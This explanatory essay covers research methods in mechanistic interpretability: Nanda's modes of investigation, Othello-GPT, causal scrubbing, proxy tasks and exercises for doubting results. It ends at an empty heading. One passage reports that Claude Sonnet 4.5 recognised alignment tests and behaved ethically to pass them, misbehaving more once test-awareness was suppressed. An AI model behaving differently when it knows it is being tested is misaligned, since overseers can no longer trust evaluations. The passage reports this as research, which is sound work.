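When Nanda is confirming, he assumes that the model's behaviour has a cause he can understand, guesses what it is, and runs experiments that should come out a certain way if the guess is right. When he is red-teaming, he tries to break a hypothesis that has held up so far, because he has started to worry about wishful thinking. He told the interviewer, who had assumed otherwise, that he still thinks he is right at that point but feels insecure about it, so he tries to prove himself wrong.

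He calls the remaining mode "gaining surface area". When a system confuses him and he doesn't know where to begin, he makes plots and follows whatever seems odd, without much of a plan. He said this mode had been his most productive and had led to his biggest insights.

The interviewer also noted an apparent contradiction between Nanda's advice to start with hypotheses and his repeated emphasis, on another podcast, on being willing to be surprised. Nanda replied that the two go together, because someone with no expectations will have trouble noticing a surprise. He suggested setting a timer for five minutes and writing down possible explanations. He said four were much better than none, and two might be ideal, as long as the researcher remembered that both were probably wrong. Comparing two explanations also guards against a problem with seeking confirmation, because an experiment designed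 to distinguish them can't support both.

His most practical remark on scepticism was that people often calculate something and decide that it is large without working out what they would have got by shuffling the data, rotating it at random or guessing. When they do, the number sometimes turns out to be unremarkable. He was equally wary of powerful probes, because a probe has to be too simple to work out the answer itself. GPT-3, attached to a much weaker language model as a "probe" for nouns and verbs, would identify them perfectly well, but only because GPT-3 can do grammar.

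He also disliked two habits that he thought others brought to the field. He said many machine learning researchers focused on raising benchmark scores and had given up on finding out what a model had learned. Some people from theoretical AI safety work built elegant accounts of toy models and never checked them on real ones.

### Othello-GPT

Nanda's work on a game-playing model shows all of this in practice. In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's pieces flips them to their own colour, so one move can change squares far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on random legal games, written as lists of moves, to predict the next legal move. They gave it no board or rules, and wanted to know whether it had learned to track the board anyway.

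Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with only 1.7% for non-linear probes, each a tiny neural network with one hidden layer. The non-linear probes failed on a model with random weights, so they were picking up something the model had learned. The researchers also altered the activations step by step until the probe read a different board, and the model then made moves that were legal on the new board.

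Nanda found the results impressive but suspected that the methods were more powerful than they needed to be. He explained why in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023). The model might have stored the board in a form that no set of directions could capture, or it might have stored something simpler along directions, from which the non-linear probe computed the colours. He thought the second more likely, though he counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence for the first. The answer mattered a lot because most interpretability methods look for directions. Chris Olah, who had led Nanda's team at Anthropic, had already made the same prediction in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers. Wattenberg expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

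The simpler thing turned out to be whether the piece on a square was "mine" or "theirs", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The model predicts moves for both players, and black's legal moves become white's if every piece changes colour, so it makes sense for the model to represent the board this way.

A linear probe for colour fails in this case because a piece's colour depends on the product of two values. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when *m × p* = +1 and white when *m × p* = −1.

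A linear probe that reads these two values can only compute a score *um + vp + k*, with fixed numbers *u*, *v* and *k*, and call the piece black if the score is positive. The piece is black when *m* and *p* are both +1 or both −1. The scores in those two cases add up to 2*k*, so *k* has to be positive. The piece is white when one value is +1 and the other is −1. Those two scores also add up to 2*k*, so *k* has to be negative. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can easily compute the product of *m* and *p*, and Nanda guessed that the non-linear probes had learned to do this. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which probably helps explain why the original error rate wasn't worse.

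His hypothesis predicted that a linear probe would work if he trained it only on moves where the same player was to move, because *p* would then never change and colour would be the same thing as ownership. This prediction could easily have failed, but the probe was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he swapped its answers for black and white, as the hypothesis predicts.

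Next he tested whether the model used this information. He replaced the activation *a* with *a* − 2(*a · d*)*d*, where *d* is the direction for a square, with length 1. This reverses the sign of the activation's component along *d* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so a piece that was "mine" becomes "theirs". The model then made moves that were legal on the altered board.

Nanda called this the weakest part of his investigation. The interventions needed some tuning, didn't always work, and had only been tried on individual cases. Stronger evidence came later that year. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) developed the result into a paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which made Wattenberg a co-author of work that overturned his own expectation. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023),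 reports that interventions along linear directions affected the predicted move at certain layers, and that the model seems to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

### What the write-up shows a beginner

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours over a weekend and published an account of how he did it, including the attempts that failed. Papers usually leave those out, so a beginner who reads only papers may think that researchers begin with the right hypothesis.

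He began with little idea of where to look, and studying attention patterns didn't help. He wanted to compare two games that differed in one important respect, but he couldn't find a principled way to construct them, so he settled for changing only the last of 30 moves. When he copied activations between the two versions, one neuron out of thousands restored about three-quarters of the original score for a particular square. This surprised him enough that he dropped everything else to study the neuron.

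Nanda looked at the moves in 50 games that most activated a neuron in Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. In some, a certain square was black and its neighbour white, and in others the colours were swapped. He saw the pattern only after reversing the colours on alternate moves. Top-activating examples had misled researchers interpreting BERT's neurons, but they did not mislead Nanda, because he used them to form a hypothesis and then tested it by a different method.

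His instinct at that point was to check many more neurons. Instead he trained the probe straight away, although he had never trained one before, because the idea would be important if true and the probe could test it quickly. He chose a layer without much thought, and it happened to work. He warned beginners against copying his speed, since cutting corners is safer with experience, and anyone who does it needs to go back and check afterwards. He also thought he had been lucky, and one successful weekend is weak evidence that a way of working is reliable.

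The account also shows how unevenly a researcher can divide a project among the three modes. Nanda spent most of the weekend gaining surface area. The probe was an attempt at confirmation, although it could have failed. He did comparatively little red-teaming before publishing, and partly made up for this by saying which results he trusted least. Beginners who are less aware of their weakest evidence can't do the same.

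### Causal scrubbing

Red-teaming depends on the researcher thinking of the right objection. In December 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, proposed a more mechanical test called causal scrubbing. Nanda described it in *200 COP in MI* as his favourite attempt so far at a general technique for confirming hypotheses.

Ordinary activation patching usually makes a swap that should change the output, whereas causal scrubbing makes every swap that should leave it unchanged if the hypothesis is right. Suppose a student thinks that when a language model completes sentences about exams and jobs, component A detects whether the news is good or bad, component C uses this to choose a happy or unhappy word, and component B plays no part.

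1. The student writes the hypothesis as a graph. An arrow runs from the kind of news to A, another from A to C, and another from C to the output. The student also states which part of the real model each point on the graph corresponds to. B has no place on the graph.
2. For each test sentence, the student resamples whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. B's activation comes from a sentence chosen at random. A's activation comes from a random sentence with the same kind of news, so "I passed the exam" might get its activation from "She was offered the job".
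3. The student runs the rest of the model with these replacements and measures its loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next word, averaged over many sentences.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely rise. To judge the size of a rise, the student can compare it with the loss when the output comes from an unrelated random sentence:

score = (*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(random) − *L*(original))

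For instance, if the original loss is 1, the random loss is 3 and the scrubbed loss is 1.4, the score is 1.6 / 2, or 80%. The missing 20% means that something the student dismissed as irrelevant matters. Perhaps B contributes, or A also distinguishes exams from jobs.

Redwood planned its training programme REMIX, which ran in Berkeley over the winter of 2022 to 2023, around causal scrubbing. A large group of participants would work in parallel on explaining behaviours of small models, using the method as their common test. For newcomers, the main benefit may come from the first step, drawing the graph. A student can't just write "this component is involved in happiness", because the graph must specify what the component responds to and what it ignores.

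A high score, however, is impressive only if the hypothesis rules out a lot. A student could claim, for example, that every detail of every activation matters. This explains nothing, but it scores 100% because it permits no swaps and so the loss doesn't change.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between labels that permit the same swaps. If every happy sentence in the test set ends in an exclamation mark and no unhappy one does, "A detects good news" and "A detects exclamation marks" will get identical scores. Because the loss is an average, a wrong hypothesis can also do well if the swaps improve some predictions while damaging others. Redwood's researchers acknowledged that some false hypotheses would survive the test, so it was better suited to rejecting explanations than to proving them.

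Beginners outside such programmes faced a more basic obstacle, because they would have had to write the software for causal scrubbing themselves. Nanda noted at the time that no open-source version existed.

### Touching reality

Some newcomers weren't running experiments at all, so methods for testing a finished hypothesis couldn't help them. Lawrence Chan, who had worked on causal scrubbing, wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* about a month after ChatGPT's release. He later explained that conversations with MATS and REMIX participants, among others, had prompted it. The typical newcomer he met had read a few machine learning papers and more online discussion of AI safety, and was trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project. Sometimes a mentor had assigned the project.

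Chan described two opposite mistakes. Some new researchers spend months on a detailed plan and then discover that its components don't work as expected. Others run experiments constantly but refuse to think about why anything happens, so they make small improvements by trial and error and follow whatever is popular. He associated the first mistake with people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and the second with researchers in universities and companies, though he admitted to making both.

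The post is about the first mistake. Chan uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on whether one's beliefs are right, usually from an experiment and occasionally from a mathematical proof. Writing code alone doesn't count. One reason to do this early is that a newcomer's ideas are probably bad. Published claims are also often misleading, and even methods that work may depend on details the paper leaves out. A concrete example also makes it easier to tell whether the person giving feedback has understood the idea.

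Chan drew on his own failures to explain why people put off testing their ideas. He once spent a month on networks with a tree structure, on the theory that language is tree-shaped, and mostly fixed implementation problems instead of testing the theory on a small task. He thought he persisted because he believed he had no other ideas. He also spent several months trying to use Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate their own uncertainty, because well-known professors had published exciting results with them. An engineer later found that many of the algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. An afternoon testing it on such a problem might have saved him most of that time. But he thought the biggest cause of delay was that experiments involve a lot of tedious work, while discussing ideas is fun.

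His main remedy is to look for the ways a project could fail and test those first. A researcher can make a toy version of the problem, or replace a difficult component with a shortcut. Someone designing a debate between language models, for instance, could begin with human debaters. If the debate doesn't work with people, there is little point in training the models.

This advice could easily make things worse for an interpretability student who runs many quick experiments and keeps the one that worked. Chan avoids this by recommending experiments that might show the project isn't viable. For a student with a happiness vector, that means running the random-vector control early.

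In *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Chan warns that he wrote most of these posts in about three hours and that some readers may need the opposite advice. In December 2024 he concluded that the core idea of *Touch reality* had held up, but that he would no longer actively recommend the post because AI safety research had become much more empirical and others had since published the same advice. As more newcomers ran experiments early, the mistake of believing results without asking why they happen, which he had left for another post, deserved more attention.

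### Many newcomers and few mentors

Nanda told The Inside View that the field had grown to between 30 and 50 people. He invited people in mainly because he thought the field was badly neglected given how important it might be, and that small models offered plenty of problems nobody had tried. He also believed that people learn research by doing it, so beginners needed to work on real problems before they were ready.

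Critics of fast growth in AI safety worried that programmes such as MATS would train more people than the field could employ, and that some of those people would end up making AI more capable. They also feared that an influx of newcomers who deferred to their mentors would weaken the field's thinking. In a public reply in 2023, MATS accepted that these were real concerns and argued that it already took steps against them, such as encouraging participants to take ownership of their projects and not defer to mentors unnecessarily.

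On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the related objection that publishing interpretability research might do more to improve AI in general than to make it safer. Nanda replied that the concern was valid and was his best guess at how his work could do more harm than good. He was less worried about research on small models, which he recommended to beginners.

He also shared some of the worry about standards. He told The Inside View that people without good intuitions about transformers often write papers that are "garbage". But he thought anyone could remedy this by working through exercises and reading key papers closely. Keeping newcomers out wouldn't have guaranteed good standards, since experienced researchers had produced the saliency maps that failed their sanity checks. Newcomers could also help correct the field, as Makelov and Lange did when they found the patching illusion during their MATS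 fellowship, though that is only one example and Nanda supervised them closely.

Most readers of the guides had nothing like that. Nanda wrote in *200 Concrete Open Problems* that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor, and apologised that he could take on only so many people. He suggested approaching more junior researchers, such as PhD students. Chan, too, found good collaborators by far the most useful help in grounding his ideas, because they could think of obvious tests for those ideas much more easily than he could. A reader working alone in a free notebook could follow the guides to load GPT-2 and find a happiness direction, and could read that the next step was to try to break the result. It was much harder to judge whether the attempt was serious without somebody else to look at it.

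## Neel Nanda's account of the research process, 2025

In his early guides, Neel Nanda told beginners to try to break their own results, but said little about when in a project to do it or how to tell whether they had tried hard enough. In the spring of 2025, having supervised more than 20 papers, he set out a fuller method in four posts. *How I Think About My Research Process*, dated 26 April, divides a project into stages. *My Research Process*, published the next day, covers the mindsets he thinks researchers need at every stage: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. In May he added a post on research taste and another called *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. His guide for people entering the field, updated in September, turns the same ideas into a programme of short projects with exercises and time limits.

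Nanda's four stages are ideation (choosing a problem), exploration (learning enough to have a hypothesis), understanding (testing the hypothesis) and distillation (reducing the findings to a few claims and presenting the evidence). In 2023 he had called exploration "gaining surface area", and understanding combines his earlier modes of confirming and red-teaming. He expects people to move back and forth between stages. He says the scheme has worked for him and the people he supervises, but he doesn't claim it is the only good one.

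### Ideation

The goal of ideation is to find a problem worth working on. Nanda thinks this is the slowest research skill to learn, so he tells beginners to take an idea from a mentor or extend a paper they have read closely. When they are ready to choose for themselves, he has them spend at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas, rate them by gut feeling, and question the best few, for example by asking how surprised they would be if they worked on the idea for a month and found nothing interesting. A student who wouldn't be surprised has reason to hesitate before starting.

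In the post on research taste, Nanda says that people generally become confident in their ideas long before their intuitions are any good. He often mentors people who start out too attached to a flawed idea and don't take criticism well, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them. He recommends writing down beforehand what you expect to happen and why the idea seems good, so you can compare them with the outcome. He doesn't want people to lose their conviction altogether, because it gets them through the setbacks every project has.

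### Exploration

The goal of exploration is to gain information. A project may begin with only a broad question, such as what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to chat. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. He says working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. He suggests that beginners make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are fast enough, change approach after two hours without learning anything, and switch to another problem if two or three approaches lead nowhere.

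Researchers at this stage risk settling on the first plausible explanation. Nanda advises assigning most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet", because the usual way of testing hypotheses assumes that the researcher can list them all. He also advises asking, before moving on, whether any odd results remain unexplained and what else could have produced the observations.

In one exercise in Nanda's beginner's guide, the student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The student then builds a happiness vector from the smallest GPT-2's average activations on these prompts and uses it to steer GPT-2's writing. Another language model rates how happy the text seems, and the rating should go up.

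Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the vector represents a happy mood, a 20% chance that it represents exclamation marks, and a 60% chance that it represents something else. Suppose also that the rating has a 90% chance of going up if the vector represents a happy mood, 60% if it represents exclamation marks, and 30% otherwise. Multiplying each explanation's probability by the matching chance gives 0.18, 0.12 and 0.18. If the rating goes up, the probability that the vector represents a happy mood becomes 0.18 / 0.48, or 37.5%. A student who considered only the two named explanations would have calculated 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%, from the same experiment.

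The 30% is the least reliable number in that calculation, because nobody can estimate well how likely an observation is under an explanation that nobody has thought of. Nanda thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill. He uses Bayesian reasoning (starting with a probability and adjusting it as evidence comes in) mainly to remind himself which questions to ask.

Nanda accepts weaker evidence during exploration than at later stages. He considers it fine to study a single prompt in depth, or to believe something false for a while, as long as the researcher keeps gathering varied information and habitually tries to falsify new beliefs.

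### Understanding

The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. The goal is to become convinced that the hypothesis is true or false. In the mindset post, Nanda recommends asking which of two hypotheses made an observation more likely, not only whether one's favourite hypothesis predicted it.

With the numbers above, a higher happiness rating favoured the hypothesis that the vector represented mood over the hypothesis that it represented exclamation marks by a factor of only 1.5. The student could get better evidence by adding a few lines of code to prevent GPT-2 from producing exclamation marks, then steering again. If the rating then had an 80% chance of going up under the mood hypothesis and a 10% chance under the punctuation hypothesis (also invented figures), a rise would favour mood by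 a factor of eight.

Nanda considers designing experiments like this a deep skill, and he admits he isn't sure how to teach it except through experience. He imagines that the hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and looks for a consequence that would make a good test. He also suggests studying the most important experiments in papers one admires. In the post on research taste, he describes having a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe and feeling an uncomfortable "sense of instability" about it. He looks for the source of that feeling, works out what he would expect to see if the possible flaw were real, and designs an experiment to check. This probably works well for someone who has seen many results fail, but a beginner may feel no instability about a result that is completely wrong.

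His earlier warning about overlooking simple explanations applies at this stage too. In some models, for example, the first MLP layer matters a lot for every input. A student who finds that it matters for prompts about happiness may have learned nothing specific to happiness, and can check by trying prompts about something else. This stage also needs more quantitative evidence than exploration does, and randomly chosen examples wherever the evidence is still a case study.

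### Distillation

By the distillation stage, the researcher is fairly convinced of the findings and tries to compress them into concise, rigorous claims and communicate them. Nanda asks for stronger evidence than in the previous stage, because readers are more sceptical than the researcher and haven't seen everything the researcher has. He wants another long round of red-teaming. Writing also helps, since people often notice a missing experiment only when they try to explain their results. If the findings are messier than they seemed, he tells people to go back to an earlier stage and not to treat this as a failure.

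The main temptation is to choose the story that looks best, by leaving out a negative result, exaggerating a claim to get it published, or not mentioning an important limitation. Nanda argues that this doesn't work even for selfish people, because the experienced researchers they most want to impress are the hardest to fool. He thinks much less of a paper when he spots a serious limitation that it doesn't mention. He also says he has received only positive responses to the negative results he has published.

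Nanda's experience may not apply to everyone, because he leads a well-known team and conference reviewers may be less receptive to a student whose first paper reports that nothing worked. He recognises this pressure, and warns that people who think about conference acceptance from the start may choose questions and evidence to suit reviewers.

### Exercises for doubting a result

According to Nanda, "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside", but like doing research. He therefore thinks telling people to try harder to be sceptical is fairly ineffective, and his beginner's guide gives them specific things to do instead.

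Before testing a hypothesis, the student sets a timer for five minutes and lists ways it could be false. For the happiness vector, the list might include:

- The happy prompts were longer than the sad ones, and the vector represents length.
- The model doing the rating gives high marks to any emphatic text.
- The averages included the first token of each prompt, whose activations are often abnormally large.
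- Any vector of this size would have changed the rating.
- The student tried ten steering strengths and reported the one that worked.

The student then turns the items into experiments, such as matching the lengths of the prompts or steering with a random vector. In his guide, Nanda warns about the first token and tells students to try many strengths, because the effect of a steering vector depends heavily on its size. Trying many strengths makes the last item on the list hard to avoid. One remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, searching over strengths for the random vector in the same way.

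In Nanda's two variations, the student either writes the best possible case for the hypothesis and notices where the argument feels weak, or spends the five minutes on other explanations for the observations, as Nanda had suggested in 2023. He also suggests asking an AI model to attack the argument, though he thinks this probably won't work.

For longer projects, he recommends imagining a conversation with a really obnoxious sceptic who keeps inventing reasons why the result is wrong. The student asks what experiment would leave this person with nothing to say. A student who only lists objections can stop at the ones that are easiest to answer, while the imagined sceptic also challenges the answers. For example, if the student blocks exclamation marks, the sceptic might say that the vector makes GPT-2 write about parties and holidays, and that the rating reflects the subject rather than the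 mood. The student would then have to steer text about a fixed subject, such as a bus timetable. The exercise can't fully replace another person, because the student has to think of the sceptic's objections.

Nanda has students keep a running document of "things I believe to be true". Whenever they feel they have more or less proved or disproved something, they add it along with the hypothesis, the experiments and the results. He also recommends a document of highlights for exciting findings, but the record of beliefs is more useful when something goes wrong. For example, a student who discovers that a rating model was broken can look up which claims relied on it.

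To practise spotting subtle illusions, students look for flaws in published papers and ideally rerun the experiments, as Nanda's earlier guides also recommended. Flaws should be easier to see in someone else's hypothesis because the students have no stake in it. Even great papers contain flaws and arbitrary choices, but Nanda has noticed that new researchers tend to assume everything in a paper was done for a good reason. He also suggests stopping partway through a paper to predict its methods, results and limitations. One starter project in his guide is to rebuild some published probes for true and false statements on a newer model, then look for cases where they fail.

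In the guide, students start with research projects of one to five days. After each one, they spend at least an hour on a post-mortem, reviewing what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made, and what to do differently next time. After two to four weeks, they move on to sprints of one or two weeks. Each sprint ends with a post-mortem of an hour or two and a decision about whether to continue, and the default is to drop the project unless it looks really promising. This default may encourage honesty as much as it saves time. Nanda often sees people strain for a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing, and someone who already expects to move on has less reason to defend a weak result.

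### Why exciting results deserve extra doubt

Nanda tells beginners to assume every result is false until they have shown otherwise, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones. He argues that most true results are not exciting, but a fair number of false ones are. If so, learning that a result is exciting should lower our confidence in it.

We can test this with invented numbers. Suppose students investigate 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and use a test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 pass, and of the 900 false ones, 180 pass. So 80 of the 260 hypotheses that pass are true, or about 31%.

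If only 2% of the more exciting hypotheses are true, then 16 true ones and 196 false ones out of 1,000 pass the same test. Because fewer of these hypotheses are true to begin with, one that passes is true only about 8% of the time.

Further tests help quickly if they are independent, meaning that a false hypothesis that passed the first test is no more likely than any other false hypothesis to pass the next.

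| Independent tests passed | If 10% of hypotheses are true | If 2% of hypotheses are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| One | 31% | 8% |
| Two | 64% | 25% |
| Three | 88% | 57% |

Tests of a single model are often not independent. Suppose the student measures happiness on two sets of prompts but uses the same rating model for both, and that model gives high scores to anything emphatic. A false hypothesis that passed the first test because of this flaw will probably pass the second too. If false hypotheses that passed the first test pass the second 50% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that a hypothesis that passed both is true is 42% instead of 64%. If they pass it 80% of the time, as true ones do, the probability stays at 31% and the second test adds nothing. A better second test would measure happiness differently, for example by asking people to rate the text.

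A stricter test can also replace several weak ones. If only 5% of false hypotheses pass, a single pass raises the probability of the ordinary hypothesis from 10% to 64%, the same as two independent passes of the original test.

The argument also depends on whether exciting hypotheses are less likely to be true. If 5% of true hypotheses and 27% of false ones were exciting, for example, the share that are true would fall from 10% among all hypotheses to 2% among exciting ones. Of the original 1,000 hypotheses, 5 true ones and 243 false ones would be exciting. Nobody has measured these proportions in interpretability, and they probably depend on why the result is exciting.

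A low starting probability makes sense for a result that is exciting because it contradicts what researchers already had good reason to believe. But a result can also be exciting because it would matter a lot if true, which doesn't make it unlikely. Nanda's Othello-GPT result was of this second kind, and he had thought it likely before he tested it. Such a result may still deserve more tests, because a mistake about something important does more harm.

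Bugs are another reason for suspicion. If a student accidentally leaves the label in the text, a probe can reach almost perfect accuracy, and the mistake will look like a discovery. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes a larger case of a misleadingly good result. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This result also needed checking, because subtracting a vector can have side effects unrelated to recognising tests.

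Dull results can be wrong too. In the example, an ordinary hypothesis that passes one test is still more likely to be false than true, and people may be less inclined to challenge it because they don't care much about it.

### How many papers fail

In the mindset post, Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that nobody tested a simple, boring explanation for the results. In his beginner's guide, he says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

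The estimate is Nanda's judgement from reading and supervising a lot of this work. He didn't draw a sample of papers, define "useless" or count anything. A paper that is useless in his sense may still be correct, since a claim can be true even if the experiments don't rule out a boring alternative. To measure the proportion, researchers would have to choose papers at random, agree on the alternative explanations for each one, and run the missing tests. Even if the real figure is much lower, a beginner still can't safely build on a published result without checking it.

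### Which skills come first

In his guide, Nanda sorts research skills by how long researchers take to find out whether they applied them well, and he tells beginners to learn them in roughly that order, shortest first.

| Time to get feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the concepts of the field; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
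| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

In his post on research taste, Nanda compares learning research skills to training a neural network, which needs a lot of data. A student may debug hundreds of experiments in a few months but choose only two or three major projects, so the judgement needed to choose them develops slowly. Mentors can speed this up by immediately telling students what they think of an idea.

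Some of the skills in the first row have slower parts. Nanda classes deciding whether the results support a conclusion as a medium-speed skill, and spotting subtle interpretability illusions as a slow one. A beginner who follows his programme can therefore produce interesting results within weeks, well before learning to recognise how they could be misleading. Beginners can use the five-minute list and the imaginary sceptic in the meantime.

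Treating doubt as a skill learned from feedback is a problem because a student with no correct answers to check against may never get that feedback. Even in the post-mortem, the student won't notice a wrongly labelled vector, because they already believe the result. A few of the starter projects avoid this. In one, the student investigates models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep a secret word, and tries as many methods as possible to find it. Because the right answer is known, students can learn which of their methods they should have trusted.

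### Checking a result against a task

In December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind extended this idea to the whole field. The team observed that researchers fool themselves easily and proposed that they validate their work on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task that gives feedback now and tracks progress towards a goal that researchers can't yet test directly, such as making future models behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them. For research that aims at understanding, the task can simply be to make a falsifiable prediction from the hypothesis and test it. For example, researchers could predict a minimal change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively.

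The team's main example is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The researchers measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations using only a few directions at a time. They improved this score but couldn't say what the improvement meant or how small the remaining error had to be. They learned more by testing their prediction that probes built from SAE directions would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of data, which turned out to be mostly wrong. They still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but gave them lower priority.

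For curiosity-driven projects, the team limits exploration to about two weeks, then looks for a proxy task to validate its findings. If there isn't one, it moves on. The team admits that proxy tasks can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss any deception the model doesn't announce. The team therefore recommends red-teaming the task as well as the result, such as by testing on a different kind of data.

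A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a reasonable objection to choosing problems by their expected benefits within ten years, which the team also favours. It applies less to testing predictions, because a researcher can pick a question out of curiosity and still check the answer, although two weeks may be too short for some questions to produce anything worth checking.

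### When doubt gets in the way

Nanda also warns against too much scepticism, particularly during exploration. A researcher who waits for proof before following up a promising idea will never learn enough to design a good test for it. In the happiness vector example, the student has to assume for a while that the vector represents mood to ask what else should be true if it does.

Even in the understanding stage, Nanda doesn't want researchers to test every claim equally hard. If a claim is minor or already very plausible, he thinks a brief argument that could be wrong may be enough, and the researcher should move on to something more interesting. This is sensible, but it lets beginners skip exercises they need, because they are the most likely to misjudge which claims are plausible.

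Nanda's advice to move fast is also in tension with his advice to be careful. He wants researchers to start with quick, rough experiments and to look for the fastest way to discover that a project is doomed. He admits that people can become sloppy when they hurry and introduce bugs that slow them down later, and he calls the balance hard. Some of his advice serves both aims. Trying code on a small model first saves time and can expose mistakes, and running a quick experiment that could disprove the hypothesis lets a researcher be both fast and sceptical. But a student under pressure to make a plot every few minutes may not stop to ask what each one means, so Nanda tells people to keep making time to think.

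Nanda's beginner's guide encourages students to use AI tools to write research code because this makes them much faster. But if an AI tool wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he recommends rewriting that code by hand before publishing, in case a bug produced the result.

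## From a convincing result to a narrow claim, 2025

A student who has tried hard to break a result and failed still has to decide how much to claim. In his May 2025 post on writing papers, Nanda advises reducing a project to one to three specific claims and giving each its own evidence. He keeps the number small because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. The "Doing Good Science" part of his beginner's guide adds rules about examples, baselines and limitations.

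### Choosing the claims

Nanda suggests that students list what they have learned from the project, show the list to someone else, and ask which items they themselves would be comfortable defending. For each claim they keep, they pick the one to three most important experiments and ask whether the evidence could be right and the claim still wrong. The happiness vector claim could be wrong in this way if the vector actually tracks exclamation marks, so the student would need to rule that out.

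Stronger claims need more evidence. "At least one direction in GPT-2 makes its writing more cheerful" is an existence proof, and a single trustworthy example is enough to support it. "Most language models have such a direction" is a systematic claim, which would require testing many models from several companies. Nanda also lists guarantees, or claims that something is always true, but only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

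Researchers can hedge a claim or narrow it, and beginners can easily confuse the two. Adding "may" to a sweeping claim makes it less confident without making clear what would prove it wrong. A narrow claim describes an experiment that somebody else could repeat.

Nanda wants researchers to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, before they start writing. He also wants them to redo the critical ones in a different way if they can, since rerunning the same code would reproduce any bug in it.

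Nanda calls the finished set of claims a "narrative", which sounds like permission to leave out inconvenient results. He recognises the danger and tells people to assume their case has a flaw and look for it, but nothing in the format requires them to. A paper with three clean claims looks the same whether the researchers found no contradictory results or left them out, so some of his other rules are meant to give readers something they can check.

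### Why chosen examples prove little

Suppose the label "happiness" fits only 30% of the passages that activate an SAE direction. A student who reads 50 of these passages can expect to find about 15 that fit, and has a 99.98% chance of finding at least five, enough to fill a figure. If the student instead drew five passages at random, all five would fit only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵).

If a good label fits 90% of passages, five random passages will all fit it 59% of the time. For a bad label that fits 30% of passages, the figure is 0.243%. Five fits out of five in a random sample therefore favour the good label by a factor of 243. Five chosen examples don't favour either label, because a researcher could almost certainly find five that fit whichever one they were testing.

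Five passages is still a small sample. A label that fits 55% of passages would pass this test about one time in twenty. If the student read twenty random passages and the label fitted all of them, the student could rule out a rate below about 86% with the same confidence.

Nanda doesn't object to studying particular cases in depth. If reading several examples by hand gives strong evidence for a claim, he tells people to report that and explain why. But he wants them to say how they chose the examples and to include some random ones, in an appendix if space is short. He also recommends including random examples of the raw data, because the data is often bad and readers may notice problems the researcher missed.

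### Predictions on record

Researchers can cherry-pick hypotheses as well as examples. A student who looks at the results first can usually find a claim that fits them. Psychologists and medical researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Nanda recommends an informal version, in which researchers keep track of which results they obtained before forming the claim and which came afterwards. For the happiness vector, a dated line in the research log would be enough: "With exclamation marks blocked, at least half of the increase in the rating will remain. If it doesn't, I stop calling this happiness."

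Nobody outside the project can verify such a log, and a researcher could leave out the predictions that failed. The log is probably most useful to the researcher, who might otherwise falsely remember expecting the result.

Successful predictions can mislead too. Nanda describes a project on a toy model in which he used representation theory, a branch of mathematics, to work out which algorithm the network should be following. He did this before he had the key evidence and felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else that also involved representation theory. A prediction is much better evidence if rival explanations imply a different result, but here an explanation nobody had thought of implied much the same result.

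### Small p-values and independent data

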